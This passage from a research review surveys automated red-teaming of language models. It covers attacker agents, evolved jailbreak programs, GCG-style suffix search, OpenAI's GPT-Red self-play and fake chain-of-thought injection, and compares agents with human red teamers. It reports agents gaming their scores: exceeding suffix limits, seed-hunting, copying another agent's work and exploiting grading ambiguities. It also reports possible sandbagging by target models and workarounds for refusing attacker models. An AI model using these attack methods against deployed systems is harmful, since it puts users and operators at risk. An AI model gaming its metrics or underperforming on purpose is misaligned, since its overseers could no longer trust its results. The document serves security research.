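| Simpler | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 |
| Simpler | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 |
| Simpler | GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 |
| Simpler | Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 |
| Simpler | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | none |
| Harder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Harder | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| Harder | GPT-5.1 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
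| Harder | Gemini 3 Pro | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

Expert plans usually gave the highest completion rate and saved a lot of effort. On the simpler network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 17 minutes with an expert plan and 199 minutes without one. But Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek did slightly better on that network with their own plans. Sonnet did better on both networks with full autonomy than when it wrote a plan first.

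These rates are hard to compare, however. Each comes from the best of several runs, and outside the expert mode the agents decided how many tasks there were, so an agent can raise its completion rate by adding easy tasks to its plan. The rates also don't measure whether the agent reached the objective. On the simpler network, Opus failed at a key step of its own plan but found another way to read the protected file. The experts had also built the network, so their plan described a route they knew existed. The plan's advantage therefore reflects both human planning and knowledge of the answer, and an operator who red teams an unfamiliar model can supply only the planning.

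The results apply only partly to attacks on AI models. In a network, most steps depend on earlier ones, so one failure can block everything that follows, whereas an agent attacking a chat assistant can usually start a new conversation. Many failures also came from faulty commands and unstable connections, which matter less when the agent calls ready-made attack methods. Two other problems seem more likely to carry over. The agents sometimes continued as if a failed step had worked, and sometimes repeated nearly identical attempts. One run used about 260,000 tokens on a task it never completed. A red-teaming agent could similarly waste its budget rewording a hopeless prompt.

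### When the agent refuses to attack

An agent that chooses attacks well is still no help if it refuses to carry them out. Dheekonda got around his agent's refusals by switching to a Kimi model. The model behind Guo and colleagues' code-substitution tool also refused some requests, so they used three models and passed any refused request to another. These workarounds limit the operator to models that will comply, and Llama's trouble with tool calls shows that a model also has to be competent.

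The attacking agent's refusals can also distort the results. If it refuses to pursue the most severe goals, the campaign will record few successes on them, and the target will look safest on goals that were never attempted. The bookshop is unlikely to have this problem, but a pharmacy testing whether its assistant reveals lethal doses might. The software should record each refusal as an untested goal, separately from attacks that the target resisted.

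Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, looked at which part of the work a model refuses. They divided each round of an attack into two jobs, diagnosing why the last attempt failed and proposing the next one. Either job could be done by the target itself, in the session where it had just been attacked, or by a separate session of the same model. They used Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and their baseline was DTAP-Red's arrangement, in which separate sessions do both jobs.

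The baseline succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. When the target diagnosed its own failures and a separate session proposed the next attack, the success rate rose to 63.2%. When the target also proposed the next attack itself, the success rate fell to 46.2%, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

The target model diagnoses failed attacks well because its session still contains the instructions, the tool results and often the reasoning behind its decision. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether the assistant rejected a malicious instruction or never found the file it needed, and the two failures call for different next attempts. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the session, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

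Refusals only partly explain why the target is poor at proposing attacks. With GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, refusals rose from almost none to 84.0% of tasks when the target had to write the next attack. With the same model in OpenAI's own framework, they reached only 3.6%, yet success on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but they don't claim to have shown intent. The separate attacker also works from a history of earlier attempts, and if the target's session lacked that history, that alone could have made its proposals worse.

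The model was the same in every arrangement, so how often it refuses to write attacks must depend partly on the context. An operator whose agent refuses could therefore try moving the attack-writing to a fresh session before switching models. This won't always work, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks under all three arrangements.

The newer GPT-5.5 was a better proposer, losing only 2.4 to 10.6 points on a selected subset of tasks when the target wrote its own attacks. Only the winning arrangement consistently kept its rank, although Kang and colleagues say that all three did. In three of the four comparisons, GPT-5.5 doing both jobs in the target's session beat the baseline, which had come second with the earlier models.

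Questioning the target also gives the tester an advantage that many real attackers lack. A scammer who plants instructions in an email can't ask the assistant why it ignored them or read its reasoning. The method can help a developer find weaknesses, but its success rate overstates what that scammer could achieve with the same number of attempts.

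## Producing attacks that nobody supplied

Most of the agents described so far chose from attacks that people had already written. Some researchers have built agents that write their own attacks, and often call the results "novel". That word can mean anything from a reworded message to a previously unknown weakness.

### Three degrees of novelty

A *new prompt* is wording that nobody has sent before, produced by a known method. Any attack method that uses an attacker model produces one on almost every trial. When PAIR's attacker model poses as a proofreader to get the ending out of the bookshop's assistant, its exact message is probably unique, but posing as a proofreader is an old trick.

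A *new combination* joins known parts in a way that nobody has tried, for example by giving the proofreader a Welsh translation and a conversation that escalates over eight turns. A combination can work much better than any of its parts, and may succeed even against a target that resists each part separately.

A *new class* of attack exploits a weakness that no known attack exploits. If nobody had yet thought of prompt injection, a customer would have found a new class by hiding an instruction in a book review that the shop's assistant would read while looking up the book. The shop would have had no defence, because it checked only what customers typed into the chat window.

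Whether an attack counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. An attack can be missing from the agent's catalogue but well known in the research literature, and language models are usually trained on a lot of that literature. Researchers can test how much an agent contributes by removing some of the parts that people supplied and seeing whether it still works.

### Adding published attacks to the catalogue

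An agent that Zhou and colleagues call the "strategy proposer" coded most of AutoRedTeamer's attacks. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for work on jailbreaking from the past year. It scores each paper on its method's novelty, difference from attacks already in the catalogue and reported success. From the high-scoring papers, it picks attacks that don't need access to the target's internals. It also combines principles from several papers into new attacks.

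The proposer then codes each attack and tries it on part of HarmBench. If the attack succeeds on less than 30% of this test set, the proposer revises the code. Attacks that pass join the catalogue.

When the proposer codes a published attack, the attack is new only to the catalogue, but the operator no longer has to follow the literature and write the code. The attacks it devises itself can be new combinations of known techniques. It is less likely to find a new class of attack, because it starts from published principles and the 30% threshold favours ideas that work early. The first version of an unfamiliar attack might reveal an important weakness even if it succeeds only 5% of the time.

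### Evolving a whole red-teaming system

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, let an agent design the entire attack procedure. GPT-5, as the "meta agent", writes programs that take a goal and search for a prompt to achieve it. The programs compete over ten generations, each with four steps:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier programs and their success rates, then writes three new ones.
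2. The software tries each program on 16 goals and returns any error messages so that the meta agent can fix the code.
3. The program with the highest success rate goes on to a test with 50 goals and joins the archive.
4. The prompts that succeeded and failed go into a memory that later programs can use.

People supplied the two programs that started the archive, the code for querying the target and the judge, and the success rate as the measure of fitness.

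Yuan and colleagues report an ASR of 100% against GPT-5.1, meaning that HarmBench's own classifier accepted at least one reply for every goal. The winning program had evolved against Llama 2 7B, a much older and smaller model, and they did not adapt it to GPT-5.1. The goals came from a part of HarmBench that they had not used during the evolution. The program used an average of 94 queries per success. It could check replies with the classifier during the attack and stop as soon as one passed.

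The 100% success rate was therefore achieved by one program that could try many times. Another program, evolved against Qwen3 8B, succeeded on 70% of goals against GPT-5.1, with 52 queries per success. The program that reached 100% succeeded on only 48% of goals against Claude Haiku 4.5 and needed 736 queries per success.

The classifier that judged the attacks also made mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had five people review 200 replies from their experiments, and the majority rejected 13 of the 151 that the classifier had counted as successes. If the same share of the GPT-5.1 successes were wrong, the true success rate against that model would be about 91%. For Llama 2 7B, the HarmBench classifier reported success on 96% of goals, but the attacks averaged 0.58 on StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of a harmful reply from 0 to 1.

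Yuan and colleagues say that the meta agent found emergent strategies and did more than recombine the archive. The winning program told the target to avoid common refusal phrases, and it made new prompts by joining halves of successful ones. Neither idea was in the archive, but both were already known, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work on suppressing refusals. The program combined known ideas in a new way, and some of them came from what GPT-5 had learned in training.

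The meta agent also kept reusing the same ideas. In the run against Llama 2 7B, all ten generations used attack templates and spliced prompts, and eight suppressed refusals. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse and suggest it happens because the meta agent's training data includes existing red-teaming research. They worry it prevents the meta agent from discovering new attacks.

In a rerun without the stronger of the archive's two starting programs, the success rate stopped improving after the second generation. By then, the meta agent had rebuilt something like the missing program's main mechanism, in which one component proposes attacks and another checks them, but the rest of the design was less robust. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 as the meta agent, the programs were much weaker and borrowed less from earlier research. The result therefore depended on human work, both in the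 archive and in the literature that GPT-5 had learned from.

### Improving the search algorithm

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents a narrower task with a more precise score. The agents had to improve on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of the algorithms that RedCodeAgent could call, and its many descendants. These attacks need access to the target's weights. They add a *suffix*, a short string of tokens (the units in which a model reads text), to the request, and keep changing it until a chosen reply becomes likely. They measure progress by the *token-forcing loss*:

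L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the full input, including the suffix; t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen reply; and p is the probability the target assigns to each token given everything before it. A loss of zero would mean the target was certain to produce the reply.

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code. It read the existing algorithms and their results, wrote a new variant, ran it, checked the loss and repeated the process. Panfilov and colleagues gave the agent a library of 33 published methods, the loss as the measure of success, and fixed limits on computation and suffix length. They could intervene if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

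In one experiment, the agent tried to make gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that other systems can use as a filter, label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of these requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

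The 80% slightly overstates the algorithm's success rate, because it is the highest among a hundred variants tested on the same 40 requests. But the algorithm succeeded on 13 more requests than the best published method, which is probably too large a lead to come from lucky selection. It also generalised better. Its loss rose from 0.13 on the request used for development to 0.23 on the held-out requests, while the best published method's loss rose from 0.02 to 0.91.

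A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the improvements carry over to other problems. The agent had to force three small models to output ten random tokens, so it could not exploit the meaning of the reply. The researchers then ran the resulting algorithm against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm made the model output the word "Hacked" on all 50 held-out instructions. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after tuning with Optuna, a program that searches automatically for good settings. The agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. However, forcing one fixed word is easier to define and score than most attackers' goals.

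Panfilov and colleagues "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". The algorithm that beat Meta-SecAlign merged two of the agent's earlier variants, both built from published methods, and the agent then made 46 versions that differed only in their settings. It came closest to a new idea in its ways of escaping dead ends, such as changing a few tokens at random when the search stops improving. One of these, iterated local search, was in an optimisation handbook by 2003. Claudini's algorithms combine existing methods in new ways, and these combinations can perform much better than their parts.

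The researchers also tested the agents without the library, giving them only GCG and internet access. The table gives the lowest loss on the random-token task, with Qwen2.5 7B as the target.

| Method or agent | Starting material | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method | Default settings | 3.78 |
| Best published method | Settings tuned by Optuna | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full library | 0.12 |
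| Claude Opus 4.6 | GCG only | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Full library | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | GCG only | 6.03 |

Without the library, both agents did worse than Optuna, which cannot devise new methods but had the published ones to tune. Opus still had some help from another published method, which it found online and used. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. When it discovered that the Claude agent was running on the same machines, it began to build on Claude's solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

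Humans also had to supervise the agents to exclude changes that lowered the loss without improving the attack. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of legitimate ideas after about 95 versions. It then exceeded the limit on suffix length, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from its previous best suffix. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the algorithm did no better on the held-out requests. On the random-token task, GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix had room for the required reply and put the reply there from the start. Its algorithm reached a lower loss than any other agent's, but did worse than the methods tuned with Optuna against Meta-SecAlign. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut.

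Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. They suspect the set-up discouraged new ideas, because an agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything, whereas a human researcher can examine a half-finished idea. They did not test this explanation.

### Training an attacker against its targets

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, in which an attacker model and several defender models learn from competing with each other. Each round goes as follows:

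1. The software picks an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code. It also chooses a goal for the attacker and the place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and the software checks that it follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The software inserts the final attack into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
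5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders learn to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it does for reinforcement learning on one of its production models.

In the environments for prompt injection through third-party content, the preset threat model usually lets GPT-Red change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It might write one search result or the body of an email, but it can't alter the search tool or the user's instruction files. It typically sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It can query the defender only a limited number of times, but it sometimes sees the defender's full record of actions, and often the probabilities of individual tokens, which is information a scammer would rarely have.

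People therefore decide what GPT-Red may touch and what it should achieve, and GPT-Red works out the attack. It isn't limited to a catalogue of attacks, but its rewards can still narrow the range it uses. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a small range of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, many of the attacks failed.

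The rewards can also favour attacks that exploit the scoring. In one environment, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. An attacker model asked the defender to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. The trick may be new, but its recorded success is an artefact of the scoring. OpenAI says its attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguities.

### Whether fake reasoning is a new class

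Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it produced what OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought" attacks. Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. The attack imitates that reasoning in text the model reads, such as a search result, so the model may treat the planted conclusions as its own. In its announcement, OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack and says an early version of GPT-Red found it, with a success rate above 95% against GPT-5.1.

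Human researchers found the same attack independently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) described it as "CoT Forgery" in March, four months before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges the paper as concurrent work and says GPT-Red discovered the attack independently, when it was still novel.

A chat model receives everything as one stream of text, with tags that mark which parts come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues designed the attack to test their theory that models identify the source of text more by its style than by these tags. They argue that a model therefore trusts text that sounds like reasoning as it trusts its own reasoning.

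They tested this with 313 harmful requests, each sent once with forged reasoning attached. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests against three OpenAI models and on 17% to 52% against three versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. When another model rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 63%. Both results support the theory that the attack works because of its style, not the quality of its argument.

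According to the theory, fake reasoning is a powerful new way to exploit an old weakness, which counts against calling it a new class of attack if a new class has to exploit a previously unexploited weakness. Ye and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on models' reasoning, and attacks that imitate system messages or the model's own previous replies, all exploit the same confusion about who is speaking. They extend the argument to ordinary prompt injection. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user's message, and 70% when the resemblance was strongest.

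Fake reasoning is closer to a new class of attack than anything Claudini or AgenticRed produced. Models that resisted nearly all the standard attacks often failed against it, so a developer who had tested only known attacks would have badly overestimated the model's security. GPT-Red also appears to have discovered the attack by competing with its defenders. It is hard to establish how much GPT-Red drew on earlier research, because its starting model may have been trained on descriptions of similar attacks, and that knowledge is harder to remove than a program in an archive.

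GPT-Red gave defenders many working examples, which OpenAI could use to train later models, while Ye and colleagues gave them an explanation, from which they could predict that other kinds of imitation would work too. OpenAI notes that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### Goals the attacker has not seen

Operators often want to test a goal that nobody used in the attacker's training. Transluce, a research lab, trains *investigator agents* for this purpose. An investigator receives a description of a behaviour and learns to write prompts that elicit it. After training on many behaviours, it can propose prompts for another one without searching from scratch. The prompts are new, and the strategies behind them may also be new to the people using the agent.

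The investigator may itself refuse to write attacks. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses a Qwen model with nine billion parameters as the investigator and two much larger models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, as targets. When the researchers trained the investigator on one behaviour at a time, some runs failed because it kept refusing. They also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to counter its refusals.

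*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a trained attacker handles unfamiliar goals. They took the goals from garak but did not use its prompts. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and scoring instructions for a judge. The attacker model, Qwen3 8B, received a goal with one of the examples and a disguise, and wrote an attack. During training it earned a reward of 1 if the judge counted the target's reply as a success, 0 if the attack failed and −0.2 if the attacker's output was badly formatted.

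The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

| Goals | Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Language model with generated marking instructions | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar | garak's detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% |

Training raised the model's success rate by 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only 8.5 on unfamiliar ones. The two sets used different judges, however, so the trained model's drop from 85% to 29% does not reflect unfamiliarity alone. The untrained model had practised on neither set, yet its success rate also fell by about two-fifths, which suggests that the unfamiliar goals were harder or that garak's detectors were stricter. The trained model's rate fell further, by about two-thirds, so its new skill probably did transfer poorly. It may also have learned to satisfy the kind of judge used in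 training.

The choice of training target also affected success on unfamiliar goals. The model in the table had the best validation results on familiar goals, but a version trained against Qwen3 8B did better on unfamiliar ones, succeeding in 37.8% of attacks. An operator who chooses an attacker by its results on familiar goals could therefore miss the better one for unfamiliar goals. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked early in training and then declined, which Padmakumar and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting to the training goals.

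The trained model drew heavily on the examples and disguises it received. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and were new mostly in their wording. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training unstable and ruined some runs.

On several unfamiliar goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the language model that prepared the instructions had changed the goal. The attackers pursued one behaviour while garak's detectors checked for another. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend vetting the goal descriptions carefully, so even an attacker that needs no catalogue may need a person to check that it has the right goal.

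## Agents compared with human red teamers

If agents can both devise and run attacks, an operator may wonder whether she still needs to hire human red teamers. Several studies have compared them with scripts or agents, but none matched the two sides on everything that affects the result.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the bookshop's engineer offers customers a prize for getting the assistant to reveal the ending, and gives her agent the same task. To learn which is the better attacker, she has to give both sides the same goals and the same target, with the same settings and filters. Both sides also need the same information before they start and after each failure, the same number of attempts, the same amount of time and the same judge.

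Studies can rarely give agents and human red teamers both the same number of attempts and the same amount of time, because an agent can send hundreds of messages while a person thinks about one. If each side gets an hour, the agent makes far more attempts, while a limit of 50 attempts each gives the person far longer to think about each one. A study can at least report success by both number of attempts and time spent.

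It is also difficult to decide who should represent the human side. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant may be a poor guide to what an expert can do. Counting a goal as achieved when anyone succeeds can instead overstate individual skill. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. An agent given a single run could score lower than the group even if it were much better than every person in it.

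### People with and without scripts

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a website where Dreadnode hosts security challenges. In each challenge, the user has to extract a secret string, called a flag, from an AI system, either by typing into a chat window or by writing a program that sends the messages. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. Counting each user's work on one challenge as a single case, users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases where they used automation and 47.6% of those where they worked only by hand.

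Both groups were people, but only one used automation. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked on the challenge by hand. Mulla and colleagues count these hybrids as automated, even if the user found the flag manually.

The users also chose whether to automate, and Mulla and colleagues say that only 3% to 5% did. (Their more precise figure of 5.2% seems to be a share of user–challenge pairs, since 347 is 5.2% of the 6,627 pairs in their data.) People who write a program to solve a puzzle are probably more skilled and determined than people who send a few messages and leave, which would make automation look better than it is. But people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so automated attempts probably involved harder puzzles, which would make automation look worse. The data cannot show which effect is larger.

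Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. Mulla and colleagues initially classified sessions by the number of requests, labelling those with more than 1,000 automated and those with ten or fewer manual. They then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious cases. A user who gave up after three messages therefore counted as a manual failure, so the gap of about 22 percentage points in success rates partly reflects persistence.

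Persistence is still an advantage of automation. In one session, a program got a chatbot to leak data from a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But a person working by hand solved another challenge in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. Dheekonda and colleagues cite the two success rates as a reason to build red-teaming agents. The rates better support giving people scripts, because the study did not test agents working alone.

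### Agents on the same puzzles

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) did test agents alone, giving 12 models 70 Crucible challenges, including some that involved fooling image classifiers or reconstructing a model's training data. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human user and could run Python for up to 100 steps. Most models attempted each challenge ten times. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once. It succeeded in 46.9% of its runs overall and 14.0% of its runs on the hard challenges.

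These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The design is still useful because the two sides had the same goals and starting information, and the website checked the flags automatically. But the software made the agents continue until they succeeded or ran out of steps, while people could leave whenever they liked, so the human solve rates include many people who barely tried.

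Dawson and colleagues also claim that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On one called "turtle", people took an average of 1,296.5 hours and Claude took 8.9 minutes. But 1,296.5 hours is 54 days, and probably nobody worked on the puzzle that whole time. When Mulla and colleagues measured solve times on the same website, they counted all the time between a user's first attempt and the successful one, including breaks. The human average for turtle also comes from four people, and each of the three models that solved it did so in only one run out of ten.

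Averages make the gap look even larger because a few people return to a puzzle months later. For the challenge "whatistheflag4", Mulla and colleagues report an average of 321.4 hours for people working by hand, but elsewhere they give 3.9 minutes, apparently the median. The models that solved it took between 1.6 and 19.9 minutes, so a typical successful person was about as fast as the agents.

People also solved some challenges that no model solved. On "extractor2", 99 of 444 people succeeded. On "popcorn", the database puzzle that took 614 attempts, 10 of 26 people had succeeded when Dawson and colleagues collected their data. In Mulla and colleagues' data, everyone who solved popcorn had used automation, so on that puzzle people with scripts did better than people without scripts or agents working alone.

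### A competition against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated attack on the same defended systems. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a competition to attack many of the prompt-injection defences, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

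The automated attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios, each combining a defence, a target model and a task. In the automated attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the software used the scores to choose which attempts to build on. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
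|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run per scenario | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that people are often more successful attackers than automated methods, and that developers should make it easy for people to test a defence. The human red teamers' combined 100% success rate is a good reason to include people, because they broke scenarios that the automated search missed. It is weaker evidence that a person is a better attacker than the search, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would have improved the search's results significantly, and the best individual broke only about two more scenarios than the search did.

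The contestants also had a harder task than the search. To win points, they had to make the assistant carry out the attacker's instruction and still complete the user's request, while the search only had to make it carry out the instruction. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants spent some of their attempts shortening attacks that already worked. In their main results, Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful whether or not the assistant completed the user's request, but the contestants had still designed their attacks for the stricter rule.

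The human success rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per submission or per challenge. On one challenge that paired GPT-5 Mini with a simple defence, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but contestants broke every challenge in the competition.

### GPT-Red in the arena

In July 2026, OpenAI reported what appears to be the opposite result. GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained against its own models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13%. The scenarios came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025.

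*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario began with an assistant partway through a task, and the attacker wrote part of an email, file or web page that the assistant was about to read. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the assistant perform a specific harmful action and hide this from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the assistant's final response.

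OpenAI rebuilt the arena internally, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The conditions on the two sides differed in several ways:

| Condition | Human contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.1 with thinking disabled, as one of 13 models with hidden names | GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's copy of the arena |
| Feedback | The assistant's response, and a verdict when they submitted an attack | A query tool that can return the assistant's full record of actions, token probabilities and comments from judges |
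| Attempts | As many as each person chose to make; GPT-5.1 joined late and received fewer than any other model | Repeated queries before submitting a final attack |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes for a contest covering all the models | Training that rewarded successful attacks |

The comparison is also valid only if OpenAI's copy kept the same judges and the rule about hiding the attack. Attacks would be much easier without that rule. Only 23.7% of the attacks that made Claude Opus 4.5 perform the harmful action also satisfied the judge of its final response.

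It is also unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI calls it a share of scenarios in its announcement and an average ASR in its paper. It can't be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, because that share was at least 35% for GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks per scenario for each model, and they saved 109 for GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios on that model. The 13% also can't be the share of attempts that succeeded, because no model's rate was above 8.5%.

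The 13% figure for humans may be the share of saved human attacks that worked when OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.1. People had written 96% of those attacks against other models. It may instead be the share of submitted attacks that the judges accepted, which was 12.8% across all the models. In either case, 13% describes an average human attack, while GPT-Red could test and revise each attack before submitting it.

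Another result from OpenAI also suggests that access to the target matters a great deal. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained as a red teamer, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could use the same query tool as GPT-Red. GPT-Red did even better, so its training evidently helped, but the gap between 13% and 84% reflects training, feedback and repeated attempts together.

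The result still weakens the assumption that people are better red teamers. GPT-Red broke most of the scenarios without having trained on them or their goals, and without hundreds of people working in parallel. For a well-defined prompt-injection task, an operator with plenty of access to the target now has good reason to start with an agent. We don't know how well a skilled person would do with the same access, because nobody asked the contestants to work through every scenario on GPT-5.1.

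OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the copied arena, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%, and all the saved human attacks were graded as failures after a person corrected one grading error. Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against people who could study it and adapt, because the model had trained against GPT-Red and the human attacks predated its release. People who had no part in the training would test it more independently, and OpenAI plans to continue using human and outside red teamers.

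### Where people may still do better

Dheekonda told Help Net Security in May 2026 that skilled people still outperform Dreadnode's agent at long-horizon reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, devising new exploit chains, and working on attack surfaces with little history. Dreadnode had not formally compared the agent with experts, so this is an informed opinion. Feffer and colleagues reach a similar view of context from the instructions they reviewed. Human red teamers could use their own judgement to turn a description of a situation into an attack strategy, while agents needed detailed specifications of attack methods. But agents could work with any interface, and people were limited to simple ones.

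GPT-Red provides some evidence against the claim about context. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real system by making a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This was social engineering tailored to a particular business, although an outsider might not have a simulation to rehearse on. No person attempted the same task.

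The arena barely tests long-horizon reasoning, because the assistant responds only once to each attack and the attacker can't build on that response over several turns. In another test, GPT-Red worked through ten data-theft tasks in sequence, choosing which to attack next and applying what it learned from one task to others. It kept making progress on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled, but again there was no human comparison.

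The case for human red teamers is stronger on unfamiliar attack surfaces. In the arena, someone else had already decided where an attack could go and what it should achieve. A human red teamer might notice a route that nobody had thought to include in the test, such as the delivery notes that the bookshop's assistant reads.

Contestants in the competition were using some version of GPT-Red's fake-reasoning attack by late 2025, months before Ye and colleagues or OpenAI published it. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in contestants' attempts. "Fake Chain of Thought" appeared in 13,878 attempts and had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. The attack is therefore not an example of an agent finding something that people had missed, though an agent may have found it independently.

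The most inventive human work came from very few people. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One attack template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 recorded examples of it came from one person. An average over all contestants hides that kind of skill, so a company deciding whether to replace its human red team needs to know how an agent compares with its best people.

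### Human competitions in 2026

Gray Swan has continued to run the competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The contest targets production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product, so it should resemble actual use more closely than the simulated conversations of 2025.

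Red teaming has also become harder for people. The top performer in the original arena, which opened in September 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly, and the new arena includes training for beginners. A falling human success rate in these contests could therefore reflect a change in who takes part as well as stronger models.

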